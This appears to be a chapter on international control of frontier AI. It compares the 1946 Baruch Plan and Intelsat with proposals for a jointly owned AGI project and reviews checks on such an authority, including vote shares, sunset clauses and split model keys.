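If the two powers insisted on off-switches, countries without one would need protection from both. Suppose each power has an independent 5 percent chance each year of abusing its switch against a third country. If that country's chips need both licences, it faces almost a 10 percent chance of a shutdown. If either licence is enough, the chance falls to 0.25 percent, though the two powers could still act together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc that signs as a single member. The bloc's licence alone could keep approved models running in those states, even if Washington and Beijing both refused. Frontier training would still need the consent of both powers.

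## Joint ownership under one international authority

Under a mutual veto, rival governments keep the most dangerous technology, and each can stop the other. Governments could instead hand the technology to a common authority, so that no state could use it to race ahead of the others or withhold it from them. That authority, and anyone who controlled it, would have great power over every country. The United States formally proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946, and some researchers now propose one for AI.

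### The plan to own the atom

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose there. Acheson's committee turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency. The best known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed plan for international control that Americans produced.

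The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop states from building bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a weapon, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owner meant to do later. If an international authority owned every uranium mine and enrichment plant, inspectors would not have to guess, because any mine or plant in national hands would itself be a violation.

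The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the world's uranium, run all the dangerous plants and do its own research, including on weapons. States could still have power stations, which the authority would license, inspect and supply with "denatured" fuel meant to be unusable in a bomb. Such fuel isn't possible, though scientists at the time believed it was. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if it gave out the weights of models with built-in safeguards, since users can then remove the safeguards.

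The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. They wanted to spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too. The United States would hand over its information and facilities in stages, and its bombs last. The plan set no deadline for it to stop making bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

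### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

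| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs the uranium mines** | The authority | Mainly private companies, under licence or inspection | Each state |
| **First step** | States share information in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | At the end | At the end | Within three months |
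| **Penalties** | None in advance | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own law |
| **Security Council veto** | No change | None in atomic matters | Applies in full |

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions effectively blocked the plan, because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and an atomic authority with no access to Soviet territory would have been useless. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their weapons programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

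### The Soviet objection and the American reply

Soviet officials argued that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, partly because of the order of its stages. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, similarly complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have stopped after the survey and kept what they had learned.

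The Americans replied that they needed the bomb because their shrinking army could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. If they destroyed it first, they would also have no leverage left to make Moscow admit inspectors. So each side asked the other to take the first risk. Smaller, simultaneous steps might have helped, but the exchange would still have been uneven, because the United States could rebuild its bombs if the deal collapsed, while the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines secret again.

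Soviet officials also expected the United States to control the authority. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, predicted that it would be "in reality, probably… American". The vote of ten to none suggests that he was right to expect an American majority. The authority would own American plants as well, but if most of its governors sided with Washington, the United States would still control those plants indirectly, while the Soviet Union would lose control of its own.

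Baruch argued for removing the veto because a violator could otherwise block its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. That is true of an open breach, but if the evidence was disputed, a majority could still have given an attack legal approval, so the veto had some value to the Soviet Union. Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was crucial that he had little room to compromise.

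Foreign inspectors would also have learned which Soviet sites to bomb. The Americans could fairly say that the authority had to locate mines before it could own them, but the Soviets had good reason to fear an attack. Several American generals and journalists favoured a preventive attack, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic plants if Moscow still refused the Baruch Plan.

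These points show that the plan would have protected the American lead for years, but not that this was its only purpose. Baruch also wanted public credit, a role for private industry and less risk for the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. And the Soviet government had a reason to refuse even a fair plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

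### Two explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. No sequence for carrying out the plan suited both sides, and any inspection thorough enough for Washington would have looked to Moscow like a mortal threat. Many American officials valued the bomb as a bargaining tool and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart beside an American automobile. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something like equal military power, a different Soviet leadership or a much greater fear of an arms race.

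According to Hatz, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors (2025) put more weight on the plan's unfair terms. They think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

A fairer version of the Baruch Plan might have succeeded if unfair terms were why the original failed, but not if Stalin was determined to have a bomb. The dates fit the second explanation better, because Stalin had committed himself to a bomb by August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. However, Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Fair terms may be necessary for an AI authority but not sufficient.

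An AI authority would also have a harder job than the atomic authority. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. The atomic authority could have done most of its work by guarding uranium and running power plants. An AI authority that wanted to stay ahead of outsiders would have to keep racing to build more powerful systems unless it could stop everyone else from building them.

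### Who would own the models?

Joint ownership could still suit frontier AI better than it suits most technologies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a structure like the one used to govern nuclear technology may fit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Frontier training meets all three conditions for now. Proposals for joint ownership take roughly three forms, which a treaty could combine.

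| | Joint project | Monopoly on frontier training | CERN-like laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the models** | The members, as shareholders | The authority | The laboratory, on behalf of its members |
| **Who votes** | Members, usually by investment | Whoever the treaty names | Each member state, with one vote |
| **Who gets the results** | Members share the profits, others buy access | All states, on the authority's terms | Everyone, if the laboratory publishes them |
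| **Can others train frontier models?** | Yes | No | Yes |

The convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Sharing results this way suits particle physics better than frontier AI models, which nobody can recall once they are public. A CERN for AI would therefore work best for safety research, which mostly produces tests and methods. Governments would also give up little power to it, because members could leave and everyone else could carry on as before.

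A joint project with a monopoly is closest to the 1946 plan. Hatz describes a 2024 paper in which Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control for emerging technologies but concede that such control has serious consequences for sovereignty and no modern precedent. Members could race against a joint project that lacked a monopoly, but a monopoly would let the project's shareholders decide what everyone else could build.

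### Intelsat, where the leader's share fell

Governments have jointly owned an important technology before. Intelsat, an international organisation, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, recounts how it began. The United States had the money and technology to build the system alone, but it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, a telephone company with little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. And it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

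Talks began in 1962. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed a temporary agreement that committed them to negotiate a permanent one.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| **American share of the votes** | About 60 percent, with a floor of 50.5 percent | At most 40 percent |
| **Basis of the shares** | Expected use, estimated from telephone traffic | Actual use |
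| **Important decisions** | The United States plus 12.5 percent from others | A board with votes by share, and an assembly with one vote per country |
| **Manager** | COMSAT, an American company that Congress created | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| **Separate regional systems** | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

(Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1 percent and says new members could take at most 17 percent of the total. Those figures would put the floor at 60.1 × 0.83, or 49.9 percent. A starting share of 61 percent would give about 50.6, which fits the stated floor better.)

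The voting rule gave the allies a real but limited say in important decisions. The United States needed the support of other members holding 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so it needed at least one European vote. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, 8.5 percent was enough for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, and the Europeans could no longer block those by themselves. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

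The United States accepted a smaller share later because it wanted to move quickly and control the early choices, such as the type of satellite. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for better terms. The first agreement also obliged the United States to call new negotiations in which every party would have a say.

Intelsat shows that a leading state can give up a majority on schedule. It is much weaker evidence that rivals can own something together, because the Soviet Union never needed to agree. The United States kept the talks out of the UN partly because it expected Soviet delays, and the Soviet Union set up a small rival system in 1971. Intelsat's members could also find alternatives, whereas a monopoly on frontier AI would forbid that kind of competition. Domestic and regional satellites competed with Intelsat from the 1970s and 1980s, fibre-optic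 cables followed, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AI

Hadshar and MacAskill recommend Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They claim only that this would be a practical way to organise a joint AGI project, not that such a project is a good idea. MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft treaty that he tentatively favours but expects to be wrong in many details.

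The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need its approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A company under contract would build the models, but the project would own them. Shares in the project would determine both votes and profits:

- **The United States** would have 52 percent.
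- **The other eight founders** would have 15 percent between them.
- **Countries in good standing**, meaning those that stay out of frontier training and do not attack members, would share 10 percent.
- **Later investors** could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could invest but not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or punishing a violation, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself, since the others would have at most 48 percent of the votes. A gap in the draft could also let the United States pass the two-thirds test alone. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5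 percent, and only the six-founder requirement would limit it.

Other countries would have very little influence. Half of the reserved 10 percent would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Brazil, with about 2.6 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.16 percent (5/195 + 0.026 × 5), while a board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment. MacAskill calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. He also says the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI".

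That may persuade Washington, but Beijing would have the same objection that Moscow had to Baruch's order of stages in 1946. China could join later as an investor, but to stay in good standing it would first have to stop training frontier models on its own, while a project with an American majority went on to build superintelligence. If China refused, it would lose all trade related to AI.

The decline in the American share of Intelsat would also be harder to copy, because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas an AGI project might make its largest owner much stronger before the shares were renegotiated. MacAskill's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The other founders would do better to write reductions in the American share into the first treaty, for example from 52 to 45 percent after three years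 and 40 after six. They have leverage at the start because American companies depend on Dutch machines and other foreign parts of the chip supply chain.

### Who would check the authority?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar consider whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without being founded as one. If AI improved itself very quickly, its owner might soon have better weapons, spies and advisers than any state. An authority that did most of its work with AI would also depend on far fewer soldiers and officials who could refuse an order than ordinary governments do.

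Opponents of AI treaties already warn about international control. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has used the phrase "globalist scheme of control", which would be a fair warning about an international body with a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one country alone, because each member will fear the others and demand checks, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. This is a good argument against handing the technology to a single government. Outsiders have less reason to be reassured, because members who watch one another closely may still agree to exploit them.

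Members might also cooperate against their own citizens. Five of MacAskill's nine founders belong to Five Eyes, an alliance that shares intelligence. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that British agencies' access to data from American mass surveillance had been unlawful until late 2014, because the public did not know the rules governing it. An AI authority would need to watch for secret training runs, and it would have to watch more organizations as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after ten years. Sixteen of today's H100 chips could do that in a month. To keep its monopoly on that ability, the authority would have to monitor universities and small companies, and member governments would want the data.

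Dividing the authority's powers would be safer, with one body to train the models, another to inspect and a third to judge violations, all with separate budgets and no shared staff. The 1946 authority would have owned the plants, licensed other users and inspected them. In MacAskill's draft, the shareholders who profit from the project also decide whether a country is in good standing, so they could vote to cut off a competing state's trade. The United States could also block any penalty against itself.

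Some checks can work inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes several for a project run by the US government alone. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse new training runs, and separate teams would estimate and manage risks. Both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could raise a formal objection through a representative who protected their identity. These rules would help prevent accidents, but they would do little to stop the project's owners from abusing it. The board would get its authority from Congress. An international board would instead need a treaty that the largest shareholder could not amend alone.

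Courts can restrain an international body they have no power over by stopping governments from carrying out its decisions. The UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected terrorist financiers without a hearing, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's order against him because he had been unable to defend himself. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. An AI treaty could let national courts refuse to enforce the authority's orders against people or companies that had no hearing. The treaty would also need to set up its own court, where excluded states could sue.

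**A sunset clause** would end the authority's monopoly on a fixed date unless the members renewed it. The treaty would have to say who got the models and data centres afterwards. Otherwise, each host government could take what was on its territory. In MacAskill's draft, half of the computing power would be in the United States and the other eight founders would share the rest, averaging about 6 percent each. The drafters of 1946 wanted plants balanced among countries so that no state would gain from a collapse.

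**Copies of the models in several states** could protect members if one of them seized the project, but complete copies are easy to steal. If nine states each had a copy and a 10 percent chance of losing it to thieves in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 61 percent. MacAskill would instead encrypt the weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to cooperate to unlock them. If each part had the same 10 percent risk and thefts were independent, the chance that thieves got at least six parts would be about 1 in 16,000. But a flaw in shared software could expose all nine parts at once. The division also protects stored models better than running ones, because chips need readable weights to run a model.

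A country outside the group has more to fear from six founders acting together than from a theft or a seizure by one founder. The treaty could give some parts of the key to states outside the group and make at least one of those parts necessary to unlock a new model. Those states could then withhold their parts until they knew what the founders planned to do with the model.
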